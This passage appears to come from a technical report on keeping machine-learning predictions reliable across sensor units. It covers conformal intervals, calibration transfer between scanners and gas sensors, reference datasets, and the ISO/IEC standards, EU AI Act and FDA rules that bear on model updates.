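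Both methods estimate the uncertainty that comes from having limited training data. They can underestimate this uncertainty when the field data differ from the training data, because all the models in an ensemble may make the same mistake. For example, five models may all return about 12.4 for a spectrum from unit B when the true value is 12.0, because none of them was trained on data from a unit with that offset.

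The *coverage* of an interval is the share of cases in which it contains the true value. Suppose the scanner's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.60, so an interval of ±1.2 has a coverage of about 95 per cent. If a unit reads 0.4 too high, its coverage falls to about 90 per cent. If it reads 1.0 too high, coverage falls to 63 per cent, but the interval on the display looks the same. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) make a related point about particle physics in *Machine Learning*, where they explain that imperfect training data may only make a classifier less effective, but a mismatch between the data used to *characterise* it and the data in use produces systematic uncertainty.

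*Conformal prediction* builds intervals from a model's past errors without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. The engineer takes 999 labelled apples that the model did not train on, calculates the size of the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The interval for the next apple extends above and below the model's prediction by the 950th smallest error. If the new apple is *exchangeable* with the 999, meaning that every order of the thousand apples is equally probable, the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This holds even if the model is poor, but the intervals will then be wide.

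The guarantee holds on average over all apples. If 2 per cent of the fruit is browned, intervals that cover 97 per cent of the sound apples and none of the browned ones still cover 95 per cent overall. Variants of the method reduce this problem by widening the interval for apples that are hard to measure. Lanza and colleagues describe a study that used several of these variants to estimate the roughness of line edges on computer chips from simulated microscope images.

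A shift in the data breaks exchangeability. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for red apples and 1.0 for pale ones, and 20 per cent of the calibration apples are pale. The 95 per cent conformal interval is then about ±1.27. If the share of pale apples in the field rises to 40 per cent, coverage falls to about 91 per cent.

*Weighted conformal prediction*, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for this kind of shift. It uses the same weights as importance weighting, here 2 for each pale apple and 0.75 for each red one. The engineer takes the 95th percentile of the weighted calibration errors, which widens the interval to about ±1.55 and returns average coverage to 95 per cent. Coverage for the pale apples alone is still only about 88 per cent.

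The new apple also gets a weight in this calculation, and because its error is unknown, the error is treated as infinite. If the new apple's weight exceeds 5 per cent of the total, which happens when it resembles almost none of the calibration apples, the interval has no finite limits. An infinite interval is useless to the packer, but it accurately reflects how little can be learned from the data about such an apple.

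Like importance weighting, the method is unreliable after a change of sensor, so the engineer has to measure the model's errors again with the new sensor. A finite 95 per cent interval requires at least 19 labelled apples, and with exactly 19 its half-width is the largest error among them. Coverage then averages at least 95 per cent over many such sets of apples, but any one set has a chance of up to about 14 per cent of giving coverage below 90 per cent. A few hundred apples would make such a shortfall very unlikely, provided they come from enough units to represent those in the field.

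## Reference objects and calibration transfer between units

Measuring the model's errors again after a sensor change can take a few hundred apples, which is impractical for each of several thousand units. The maker can instead correct each unit's signals to match those of the unit that recorded the training data. To work out the correction, both units have to measure the same thing, such as a tile, a coloured slide or a gas mixture.

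### What a reference object has to provide

Suppose a white tile has a certified reading of 60.00 with a standard uncertainty of 0.08. An engineer scans the tile five times with a unit whose repeat standard deviation is 0.20, then corrects the unit by the difference between the mean reading and 60.00. The correction has a standard uncertainty of √(0.08² + 0.20²/5) = 0.12, which replaces the 0.30 for the scanner unit in the uncertainty budget. More scans would reduce only the second term. Any error in the tile's certified value remains and is the same for every unit the engineer corrects with that tile, so the units can agree closely while sharing that error.

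A shared error does not harm the model's predictions as long as the maker corrected the training spectra with the same tile. It matters when the tile breaks or a second factory uses a different one. If both tiles are traceable to the same national standard, their stated uncertainties show how far apart their values could be. The tile also has to be stable between its own calibrations.

A reference object can meet all these conditions and still fail to reveal a difference between units that changes the model's output. The simple sugar model multiplies the difference between the readings at two wavelengths by 20. Suppose that a misplaced filter in unit B makes the first channel take a fifth of its signal from the second wavelength (a real leak would be smaller). An apple that reads 0.90 and 0.30 on unit A then reads 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78 and 0.30 on unit B, and the sugar estimate falls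 from 12.0 to 9.6 per cent. But a grey tile gives the same reading at both wavelengths, so the leak doesn't change its reading. If a tile reads 0.90 on unit A, the first channel of unit B reads 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.90. Unit B reads every grey tile correctly, light or dark, and so passes the checks of offset, gain and linearity.

The tiles are useless here because the model uses only the difference between the two readings, which is always zero for a grey tile. Reference objects have to vary in the features the model uses, so the scanner needs objects with spectra as steep as those of apples.

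Microscope scanners have the same problem with colour, because two materials can look identical to one device and different to another, an effect called *metamerism*. *Color Management in Digital Pathology* (Revie, Shires and colleagues, 2014) explains that some earlier colour targets used photographic film, whose cyan, magenta and yellow dyes have very different spectra from the stains in tissue. A correction that works for film can therefore be wrong for tissue. Stained mouse embryo has the right spectra, but it varies too much from slide to slide to make a good reference. Revie and colleagues instead coloured a biopolymer with the stains pathologists use.

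### A colour slide in four laboratories

Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial slide of this kind, called Sierra, in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*. A calibrated spectrophotometer measures the light from each patch wavelength by wavelength to determine its true colour. The laboratory then scans the slide, and software compares the scanner's colours with the true ones to create a colour profile. Applying the profile converts every image from that scanner to a standard colour space.

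The team used the slide with a model that detects and grades prostate cancer. They trained it on 3,651 biopsy slides from an Aperio scanner in Uppsala and tested it on 1,161 slide images from three hospitals, each with a different Hamamatsu scanner. Pathologists grade this cancer with the Gleason system, which is based on how the tumour grows, and the model assigns one of five grade groups. Weighted kappa measures the model's agreement with the pathologists and penalises larger differences in grade more heavily. The table gives each result without and with colour calibration.

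| Hospital (test slides) | Grading kappa | AUC for detection | Cancers missed | Benign slides flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska (229) | 0.354, 0.738 | 0.971, 0.989 | 2, 7 of 154 | 14, 1 of 75 |
| Aarhus (72) | 0.423, 0.452 | 0.964, 0.963 | 2, 2 of 42 | 1, 2 of 30 |
| Stavanger (860) | 0.439, 0.619 | 0.976, 0.982 | 121, 24 of 251 | 2, 25 of 609 |

The Stavanger results show most clearly what colour calibration can correct. Without it, the model ranked the slides well, with an AUC of 0.976, but its probabilities were far too low for the threshold. It flagged only 132 slides, although 251 contained cancer, and its sensitivity, the share of cancers it caught, was 51.8 per cent. With colour calibration, it flagged 252 slides and sensitivity rose to 90.4 per cent. Ji and colleagues call the improvement in probability calibration "striking". They show it as curves and don't give an expected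 calibration error, so these counts are the easiest way to judge its size.

Grading improved most at Karolinska, where kappa more than doubled to 0.738. Two pathologists who grade the same samples typically reach 0.5 to 0.7. The Karolinska figure is probably somewhat high, because the pathologist who graded those slides had also graded the training slides. Local pathologists graded the slides from Aarhus and Stavanger, and a colour slide cannot correct for differences between pathologists.

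At Aarhus, calibration raised kappa by only 0.03, and with 72 slides the 95 per cent intervals overlap almost completely (0.319–0.541 and 0.346–0.557). At Karolinska, sensitivity fell from 98.7 to 95.5 per cent, as the calibrated model missed five more cancers but raised 13 fewer false alarms. Part of this change may come from the threshold, which the team set separately for each version of the model so that each version missed at most one of the 67 cancers in a small tuning set. A few borderline slides can move such a threshold considerably.

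The comparison also changed the model, because the team trained one version on the original images and another on the calibrated ones. Averaging ten networks in each version reduces the effect of chance in training, but the intervals account only for the choice of test slides. Chance probably doesn't explain a rise of 0.38 in kappa, though it could easily explain a rise of 0.03.

Ji and colleagues compared the slide with two software methods that adjust an image's colours without a physical reference. The Macenko method estimates the stain colours in each image and rescales them to match a reference. It raised kappa to 0.650 at Karolinska but lowered it to 0.281 at Stavanger. The other method, a cycle-GAN, is a neural network trained to convert images to the style of another scanner. Its kappa of 0.623 at Stavanger was slightly higher than the slide's, but it lowered kappa to 0.368 at Aarhus,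 where it had only 30 training slides. Only the slide raised kappa at all three hospitals.

The slide does not correct differences in staining, which arise before the scan. It also ages, so the team used a new one at Stavanger. At two of the laboratories, they scanned the slide more than a year after the biopsies, so the colour profile may not match the scanner's state at the time of the biopsy scans. Salmon works for FFEI, which makes the slide and generated the colour profiles with a proprietary algorithm. The study had only one unit of each scanner model, so an independent repetition with several units of one model would be valuable.

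### Direct standardisation

A colour profile corrects three colour channels, whereas the apple scanner has about a hundred. *Direct standardisation* finds the correction for any number of channels from a few *transfer samples*, which an engineer measures on both units. Unit A, the master, is the one that recorded the training data. She puts its readings in a matrix S_A, with a row for each sample and a column for each channel, and those of unit B in a matrix S_B. She then looks for the matrix F that turns one into the other:

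S_A = S_B F, with the solution F = S_B⁺ S_A

S_B⁺ is the *pseudo-inverse* of S_B, which gives the least-squares solution. From then on, she multiplies every reading from unit B by F before passing it to the unchanged model.

Suppose unit B has the leak described above and the engineer measures two transfer samples.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 1.00, 0.20 | 0.84, 0.20 |
| Sample 2 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.28, 0.60 |

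The solution is F = [1.25, 0; −0.25, 1], with a semicolon between the rows. The corrected first reading is 1.25 times unit B's first reading minus 0.25 times its second, and the second reading is unchanged. For the apple that unit B read as 0.78 and 0.30, the corrected first reading is 1.25 × 0.78 − 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.90, and the sugar estimate is 12.0 per cent again. Correcting a constant offset would require an extra column of ones in S_B.

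Errors in the transfer scans carry over into F. If unit B had read sample 1 as 0.85 instead of 0.84, the corrected estimate for this apple would be 11.8 per cent. The same error would recur each time unit B scanned the apple, so averaging more scans would not reduce it. The uncertainty budget should therefore include a separate entry for the transfer.

Using two grey tiles as transfer samples would cause a far larger error. Both units read the tiles identically, but the pseudo-inverse gives a matrix in which every entry is 0.5, not one that leaves readings unchanged. The apple's corrected readings become 0.54 and 0.54, and the model estimates 0 per cent sugar. Every corrected signal is a weighted sum of the master's transfer-sample signals, and a weighted sum of grey spectra is grey. With ten transfer samples and a hundred wavelengths, any feature of an apple's spectrum that is missing from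 the ten samples is lost in the same way.

*Piecewise direct standardisation* reduces this problem by using only nearby channels. To predict the master's reading at one wavelength, it might use unit B's readings at that wavelength and the two on each side. The engineer then fits five numbers per wavelength instead of a hundred, and ten varied samples can be enough. The method suits a small shift in the wavelength scale, but it fails if stray light carries signal across the whole spectrum.

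The correction can also run in the opposite direction, from the master instrument to the second. *Graph-based calibration transfer* (2020) compared a new method with direct standardisation for two spectrometers that measure the moisture, oil, protein and starch in corn. Before model fitting, direct standardisation converted the master's 60 training spectra into the form the second instrument would have recorded, using either three glass standards or ten corn samples as transfer samples. Glass is more stable than corn but has a different spectrum. Each instrument handled this way also gets its own model, so the maker has to check for model drift as well as sensor differences.

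### Transfer between gas sensors

Metal-oxide gas sensors differ far more from unit to unit than light sensors usually do. *Global calibration models for temperature-modulated metal oxide gas sensors* (Miquel-Ibarz, Burgués and Marco, 2021) cites a data sheet under which the baseline resistance of one sensor model can vary tenfold between units and its sensitivity twofold. Calibrating each unit separately is the traditional remedy, but it is expensive.

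In *Calibration transfer and drift counteraction in chemical sensor arrays using Direct Standardization*, Fonollosa Magrinyà, Fernández Romero and colleagues (2016) used the five twin eight-sensor arrays mentioned earlier. They trained a model on one array to identify four gases and their concentrations, then used direct standardisation to convert the other arrays' signals to match the first array's. They report that the conversion worked with fewer samples than a full calibration needs. Converting an array's later signals to match its own earlier ones also counteracted instrument drift.

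*Twin gas sensor arrays* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2016) reports that the team tested one unit a day with 40 gas conditions in random order. Three units had four test days each and the other two had two each. The repeated days allow a rough comparison of the variation within a unit and between units. Units 4 and 5 are the hardest to compare, because the team tested unit 4 on days 3 and 9 and unit 5 on days 18 and 22. The matrix removes differences from both the unit and the day, but the source of a difference affects how long the correction lasts, because a fixed matrix does not follow further drift.

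*Calibration transfer in temperature modulated gas sensor arrays* compared four methods on 12 arrays whose heaters run through a cycle of temperatures. The readings along the cycle form a kind of spectrum, so neighbouring points are related. Miquel-Ibarz and colleagues report that piecewise direct standardisation gave the best results with the fewest transfer samples. However, the "secondary" arrays were the master arrays after temperature shifts of up to 50 degrees. Such shifts may be easier to correct than the irregular differences between real units.

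*Development of a Calibration Transfer Methodology and Experimental Setup* (2025) reports accuracies before and after transfer between matching arrays of six sensors. The arrays were used to distinguish untreated human urine from urine with added acetone or added 4-heptanone. Human urine is a poor reference because it varies between people and from day to day, so the chemists mixed synthetic urine for the transfer samples, using three recipes whose sensor signals overlapped with those of real urine. The master array's model was 79 per cent accurate on held-out samples.

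| Secondary array | Accuracy before transfer (per cent) | After transfer (per cent) | Transfer samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second array | 37.1 | 80.0 | 15 |
| Third array | 40.9 | 77.5 | 19 |
| Fourth array | 54.9 | 75.4 | 12 |
| Pair of arrays, from another pair | 54.9 | 76.9 | 8 |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the uncorrected second array was nearly useless. The choice of transfer samples made a large difference. Random choice exceeded 70 per cent accuracy in only one of 16 cases. Methods that spread the samples across the range of signals, or combined extreme samples with typical ones, usually did better. Using all three recipes together worked best.

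The corrected accuracies are biased upward for two reasons. The researchers tried many different numbers of transfer samples and chose the one that gave the highest accuracy on the same data they report. The arrays also sampled the same bags of vapour in parallel, and the researchers calculated the accuracy after transfer on all the samples, including those used to train the master's model. A perfect transfer should therefore have given an accuracy above 79 per cent.

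Training on several units avoids the need for transfer samples. Miquel-Ibarz and colleagues cite an experiment by Solórzano and colleagues in which a model for each array classified 100 per cent of samples correctly and a *global model*, trained on several arrays and tested on a new one, classified 99 per cent correctly. Applying one array's model directly to another averaged 91 per cent, but misclassified 62.5 per cent of the carbon monoxide samples, often as clean air, which is a dangerous error. The global model identified all the carbon monoxide samples correctly.

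In their own experiment, Miquel-Ibarz and colleagues measured the lowest concentration of carbon monoxide that a sensor can reliably distinguish from none. It was 1.05 parts per million with a separate model for each sensor and 1.38 with a global model trained on four sensors. When each sensor contributed only five calibration samples, the global model did better, at 2.09 parts per million compared with 2.76 for the individual models. They left out one of their six sensors because earlier work had identified it as an outlier. A manufacturer cannot leave out a customer's unit, so the global model would probably do worse in the field.

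A global model also avoids depending on one master unit. If the master is a poor unit, its weaknesses pass to every unit matched to it. But a global model requires recordings from several units before training, while direct standardisation can correct a product that already has a trained model.

### Correcting a model's internal representation

With a foundation model, an engineer can also correct the embedding that the model calculates from an image, instead of the image itself. Hou and Huang's method does this with a single slide from the scanner in use. It has been applied to the SCORPION data, which has ten regions per slide.

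1. To correct one region, it takes the other nine as controls.
2. It matches each control to similar regions from the original scanner, after ignoring the directions in which scanners typically differ.
3. It calculates how far each control lies from its matches along those directions, and takes the median.
4. A map, trained in advance on slides that several scanners had recorded, uses the median to predict the shift of the remaining region. The method subtracts this shift from the region's embedding.

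For two foundation models, the correction reduced the average distance between embeddings of the same tissue imaged on different scanners by 16.3 to 38.5 per cent. The 16.3 per cent reduction was for scanners that were not used to train the method.

The single slide contributes only 6.3 to 8.9 per cent of this gain. Most of the improvement remained when Hou and Huang replaced the nine controls with regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner. For one of the foundation models, a simple linear map for all slides reduced the average distance even more, by 48 per cent on familiar scanners. But on unfamiliar scanners, it materially increased the distance in 19.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with 3.1 per cent for the new method.

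A correction can reduce the distance between two scanners' embeddings without improving the diagnosis. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the cancer grade depends only on the second. A new scanner shifts the embedding by 3.0 and 0.1, and a correction leaves a shift of 0.5 and 0.6. The distance has fallen from 3.0 to about 0.8, but the shift in the second number is six times as large, so more patients near a boundary between grades get a different grade. A correction can also remove real biological differences that lie in the same direction as the scanner differences.

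SCORPION has no clinical grades, so Hou and Huang could not use it to test this. They considered a set of prostate biopsies but did not run the grading comparison, because at most six patients met the requirements for training and their minimum was ten. In a simulation where grading was highly sensitive to the scanner, the share of changed grades fell from 56.7 to 15.7 per cent. When the grading model was already robust, its agreement with the true grades barely improved. The benefit therefore depends on the model that uses the embeddings.

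The method also shifts embeddings from the original scanner, even though they need no correction. A second version reduced this side effect by 48 to 84 per cent while keeping most of the improvement between scanners. Hou and Huang also built a strict safety check, which accepted none of the corrections on SCORPION. The dataset has 48 slides, but it takes at least 52 independent cases to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of cases get worse, even if none of those tested do.

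### Reference datasets for model versions

Reference tiles and slides make sensors comparable. Comparing model versions over several years requires a maintained reference dataset, and who maintains it affects how much others can trust the results.

A maker's own reference dataset fits its product best, but its engineers are tempted to consult it often. Suppose they compare 20 equally accurate candidate models on 1,000 apples, and any two models differ in correctness on 6 per cent of them. The highest-scoring model will look about one percentage point better than the average by chance. If the engineers release it because of that score, the dataset has influenced the choice of model even though none of its apples were in the training data.

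Research groups and hospitals can separate development from testing more strictly. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, describe a plan for doing this with a prostate cancer model. The developers may use the development and tuning data freely, including data from earlier published comparisons. They fix the model and all its thresholds at a *design freeze*, and only then run it on the validation data. The plan groups these data by whether the development set included the same scanner and laboratory. Researchers can then see whether accuracy falls on slides from new scanners and laboratories, but not which of the two caused the fall. They can add new groups of patients to the validation data later without changing the original split.

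A public repository lets anyone repeat a comparison, but public data easily end up in training sets. Developers of foundation models collect images from many sources, often without a complete list that others can check. Hou and Huang acknowledge that they could not fully audit, from the available records, whether their foundation models had trained on images from the test data. Withdrawing a test set does not undo the leak once a model has trained on it. Terms of use can also conflict. The description on UCI's page for the twin arrays forbids commercial use, but the page also lists a Creative Commons licence that permits it, so a maker would have to ask which applies.

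A dataset of stored spectra becomes outdated when the scanner's detector goes out of production, because the spectra no longer match what customers' units record. Direct standardisation can convert them, but the conversion adds error to the comparison. Where possible, it is better to keep the physical objects so that a new device can record them again. This works for microscope slides, at least until their stains fade, but not for apples, which rot.

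Reference answers can also become outdated. The professional body for urological pathology has revised its grading rules, so a pathologist today may not give a slide the same grade it received in the past. Pathologists also disagree, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.70 according to Mulliqi and colleagues. Their plan is for one experienced pathologist to regrade a subset of slides from every hospital, so that differences between graders are not mistaken for differences in the model's accuracy. A maker that changes laboratories could similarly have the old and new laboratories test apples from the same crates before the switch. Otherwise, a change in laboratory method would look like a change in the model's accuracy.

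## Written standards and regulation: what they require and what they lack

Two makers of apple scanners can both report an instability of 5 per cent and mean different things, because one tested three units and the other ten. Written standards can prevent such confusion. A standard may contain a definition, a test method, a numerical limit or only a requirement to have a process. A definition of accuracy specifies what an engineer should calculate, a test method specifies which apples to scan and how often, and a limit lets her decide whether the result is good enough. If the standard only requires her company to monitor accuracy, she has to work out the rest herself.

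Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its *technical specifications* are finished documents on subjects that are still developing. Its *draft International Standards* are out for comment among national standards bodies and may still change.

### Comparing model versions

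The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), is the closest match to the comparison of f₁ and f₂. It contains definitions and test methods but no limits. All the models in a comparison must use the same test data, which must not overlap with the training data. In ISO/IEC's example of a model that distinguishes native from non-native speakers of Spanish, all recordings of one person must be in either the training data or the test data, not both, just as all scans of one apple must be kept together.

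The specification also covers significance tests, including McNemar's, and the Bonferroni correction, but it does not list the negative flip rate or the disagreement rate among its measures. For the update in the earlier example, the maker could report that accuracy rose from 92 to 93 per cent and that the McNemar test was significant, without mentioning the 250 apples that went from right to wrong. The maker would already have that number, because the McNemar test cannot be calculated without it.

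If two models were trained on different data, ISO/IEC attributes any difference in their performance to the combination of algorithm and data. This is correct for f₁ and f₂, but it does not show how much of the difference would have appeared after retraining on the old data.

Sensors can introduce what the specification calls a *channel effect*, a characteristic of the data that reflects how it was collected rather than what it shows. If all the cat pictures in a training set are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, a classifier can learn to detect blur. ISO/IEC suggests balancing the collection methods across the classes, and asks developers to report known channel effects in the training data and allow for them in significance tests. This is good advice for designing a test, but it treats the sensor's effect only as something to remove. A maker with several thousand slightly different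 units also needs to know how large that effect is.

ISO/IEC is preparing to replace TS 4213 with *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, a draft International Standard registered in May 2026. The draft extends the scope to regression, the estimation of numerical values, so it would also cover the scanner's sugar estimates.

### A change of sensor as a test of robustness

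ISO/IEC defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its performance under any circumstances. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, has three parts. ISO/IEC (2021) is an overview of existing methods, ISO/IEC (2023) covers mathematical proofs of robustness, and ISO/IEC (2025) covers statistical tests. The edition of the third part that Germany's standards institute lists for February 2026 was still a draft.

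That draft describes two tests that suit a change of sensor. In the first, the engineer measures the model's accuracy under normal and changed conditions, and the difference is the *performance drop*. In the second, she uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition she is testing and counts how often the model responds unacceptably to the change. Scanning the same apples with two sensor units produces pairs that nearly meet this requirement. The draft also mentions sensor degradation as one of the conditions to test.

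The two tests can give opposite results. In the paired capture with five scanners, accuracy ranged from 91.6 to 92.3 per cent, so the largest drop was 0.7 percentage points. But the model's flags differed between two scanners for an average of 3.4 per cent of the apples. If the maker allows a drop of up to 2 points and changed flags on up to 3 per cent of the apples, the scanner passes the first test and fails the second. The second result needs checking, because repeat scans with a single scanner changed the flag for 2.0 per cent of the apples. The draft does not require such a baseline.

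The maker chooses both limits. It has to set them before the test and justify them in its documentation, but the draft gives no numbers for them. If two makers both measure a drop of 4 points, and one allows 5 points while the other allows 3, only the first may call its product robust.

After release, the maker must regularly collect representative data and repeat the assessment with the same limits, at intervals that depend on the risk. If a network continues to learn in use, the maker must test the updated version on both the new and the earlier data. This clause applies only loosely to the scanner, which is updated in batches. However, the draft also requires any later re-evaluation to repeat the original tests and document how the network and its conditions of use have changed.

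Some of the measures the draft suggests can mislead. To test how sensitive a model is to its training data, the draft recommends retraining it on random resamples and checking how much performance varies between the resulting models. This can miss differences in individual predictions, because Prastalo and Jablonka's retrained models had similar accuracy but often predicted different classes. The draft also treats low entropy, which means confident predictions, as a sign of robustness. But a scanner that classified every apple as sound with a probability of 0.99 would have very low entropy and miss all the browned ones.

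### Conflicting definitions

ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI* (2025) adds to the confusion over vocabulary that standards should settle. This technical specification from November 2025, the second part of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, applies existing software-testing standards to AI. It defines *concept drift* as a change over time in the input data's statistical properties that reduces performance. Many researchers instead use the term for concept shift, a change in P(Y|X).

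A stricter rule on browning causes concept drift under those researchers' definition, but not under ISO/IEC's, because the spectra stay the same. If accuracy falls because of unfamiliar small, pale apples, that is concept drift under ISO/IEC's definition but not under the researchers'. A finding of "no concept drift" is therefore hard to interpret unless the test report includes the definition used.

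The rest of the specification is mainly about process. The maker identifies the risks of its system and chooses tests of the data, the model and the whole product to address them. The third part of the series, on verification and validation, is nearly finished. ISO/IEC has listed it as in final production, though the American standards institute's shop lists a 2026 draft. Parts on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and on systems that generate text are at earlier stages.

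ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality whose first parts appeared in 2024, also depends on the maker's choices. ISO/IEC defines data quality, both in this series and in the testing specification, as meeting the organisation's own requirements for a given context. The second part contains formulas for measures such as completeness and balance but sets no general limits for them, and the third sets requirements for managing quality. Unit B's spectra can be complete and include the right mix of sound and browned apples and still lead to wrong sugar estimates. The maker will notice the error only if its requirements include agreement with a reference.

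### Sensor standards stop at the signal

Sensor standards cover the device but not its effect on a model. EMVA 1288 provides definitions and test methods for cameras but sets no minimum performance. CEN/TS 17660 provides test methods for air-quality sensors and classifies them by limits on their uncertainty. Neither can show whether a classifier will label a photograph differently after a change of camera. In Cidon and colleagues' experiments, many labels changed because of file compression and image-processing software, both of which come after the raw signal that EMVA 1288's linear method characterises.

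ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is an early type of ISO document that can later become a full standard. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI from those for the whole vehicle, gathers evidence that the AI meets them, and keeps checking this in operation. The document requires this process and gives guidance on how to carry it out, but it leaves the choice of tests and limits to the manufacturer. For example, a manufacturer that switches to a new camera has to consider the effect on its pedestrian detector, but it decides how to test the detector and what result is acceptable.

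*Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (Stewart et al., 2023) proposes a datasheet that describes the sensor and the model together. It defines an ML sensor as a device that contains both and reports only the result, for example whether a person is present. The datasheet would cover the hardware, the model, the training data and the performance of the complete device. The proposal is a template rather than a written standard, and it sets no limits for a device to meet. It would still be an improvement for buyers, who now get a data sheet for the detector and perhaps an accuracy figure for the model, measured on someone else's images. To compare units, a buyer would also need to know how many units the maker tested and from which batches.

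The rules for stating uncertainty are much older and stricter, but they apply to laboratories. *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues, 2024) explains that more than 11,000 accredited calibration laboratories must follow the GUM when they state uncertainty on a certificate. Some 65,000 accredited testing laboratories must evaluate or at least estimate the uncertainty of their results, and may use alternatives to the GUM. ISO/IEC 17025 sets the general requirements for both. If the laboratory that tests the apples' juice is accredited, it must therefore have evaluated or estimated the uncertainty of its 12.0 per cent value, whereas the scanner's maker has no such duty for the scanner's 12.4.

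Even laboratories may not be ready for learned models. Klauenberg and colleagues describe a survey of European courses in which 23 of the 24 courses for laboratory staff taught the law of propagation of uncertainty. Only 8 of the 24 taught the Monte Carlo method, which strongly nonlinear models usually require.

### Gaps that practitioners report

The broadest account of what is missing comes from Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. NIST published it in March 2026 with the number AI 800-4. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, which makes 216, although the document also gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' comments and extracts from the papers by topic. Their findings match several of the measurements described earlier:

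- *Baselines and thresholds.* Attendees asked whether anybody had established a performance baseline, and wanted agreed deviations from it that would trigger a review.
- *Model comparison.* There are no systematic tools for judging which of several models is the most competent.
- *Drift.* Practitioners find it difficult to detect a fall in performance or to know when a model has become out of date.
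- *Ground truth.* The right answers often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive.
- *Uncertainty.* One attendee called recording it "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

Attendees also complained that they lacked standards to monitor against. The literature review ended in June 2025, before ISO/IEC published its overview of AI testing and the draft on statistical robustness tests. But TS 4213 was almost three years old by then, so part of the problem may be that practitioners do not know about or do not use existing standards.

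These findings are a record of opinions, and some rest on little evidence. The section on model comparison quotes a single question from an attendee and mentions one public ranking of chatbots. Comparison methods have existed for decades for scanners with known right answers, but they are harder to apply to a system that writes free text, where two different answers can both be good. Rao and colleagues say they focused on generative AI, though they consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning. This focus probably also explains why their list omits differences between sensor units.

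AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, describes problems but does not prescribe methods, so a maker cannot comply with it as it can with a test standard. NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, invites comments on how the institute can best support the people who do the monitoring.

### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. An apple scanner would be unlikely to qualify. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also mention known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, which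 could well include differences between sensor units.

The Act does not specify what level is appropriate or how many units the provider should test. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with metrology authorities and others, which implies that methods are lacking.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release, following a written plan, to check whether the system still meets the requirements. The effort has to be proportionate to the risk. The article again requires a process but sets no measure, sample size or alarm threshold, so the provider has to choose and defend these.

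An amending law that took effect in July 2026 gave providers more time to meet the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

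European standards are meant to supply the missing detail. CEN and its sister organisation for electrical engineering, CENELEC, are drafting them in a joint committee, JTC 21. One draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness, and others cover subjects such as risk management and dataset quality. Once the Commission has listed a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A draft creates no such presumption. The presumption would not make two products comparable if the standard left the thresholds to each provider, as ISO/IEC's robustness draft does.

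### A retrained heart monitor in the United States

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get permission for future changes together with permission for the device itself by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*, an option that Congress added to the law in 2022. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

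Suppose a company sells a wrist monitor that flags atrial fibrillation. The authorised version detects 92.0 per cent of patients with the condition and raises a false alarm for 10.0 per cent of those without it. Its plan allows the company to retrain the same network on new recordings from the same type of sensor to reduce false alarms. The protocol specifies a fixed test set of 1,000 patients with the condition and 4,000 without. It requires the 95 per cent interval for the change in the false-alarm rate to lie entirely below zero, and the interval for the change in the detection rate to stay above −2 percentage points.

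A year later, the company retrains the network and runs both versions on the test set. The new version removes 180 false alarms and adds 100, so the false-alarm rate falls from 10.0 to 8.0 per cent, a reduction of 2.0 points with an interval from 1.2 to 2.8. This meets the first criterion. Among the patients with atrial fibrillation, the new version detects 20 whom the old one missed but misses 25 whom the old one detected. The detection rate changes by −0.5 points, with an interval from −1.8 to +0.8, so the update meets the second criterion too. The company documents the results and releases the new version without another application. If the update had failed either criterion, the plan would not have covered it, and the company would have had to keep the old version or try again.

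The protocol had no criterion for negative flips, so it did not draw attention to the 25 patients whose condition the monitor no longer detects. The company could have included one. Under the guidance, the company proposes the measures and limits and the FDA reviews them, so two similar monitors can have different criteria.

Comparing each update only with its predecessor can also hide a cumulative loss. If the next four updates also lost 0.5 points each, every one would pass, but the five together would reduce the detection rate by 2.5 points. Comparing every update with the originally authorised version, as the FDA's guidance recommends for planned changes, would reveal the loss. By the fifth update, the company would also need some fresh recordings alongside the 5,000 it had used each time.

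Suppose the company wants to use a new optical sensor. The plan doesn't authorise this change because it covers only retraining with the existing type of sensor. If the company had expected the change, it could have included the new sensor in the plan, along with a crossed experiment on the same patients. The FDA's guidance allows for such changes, but it is not a test standard and does not prescribe how many units of each sensor to use.

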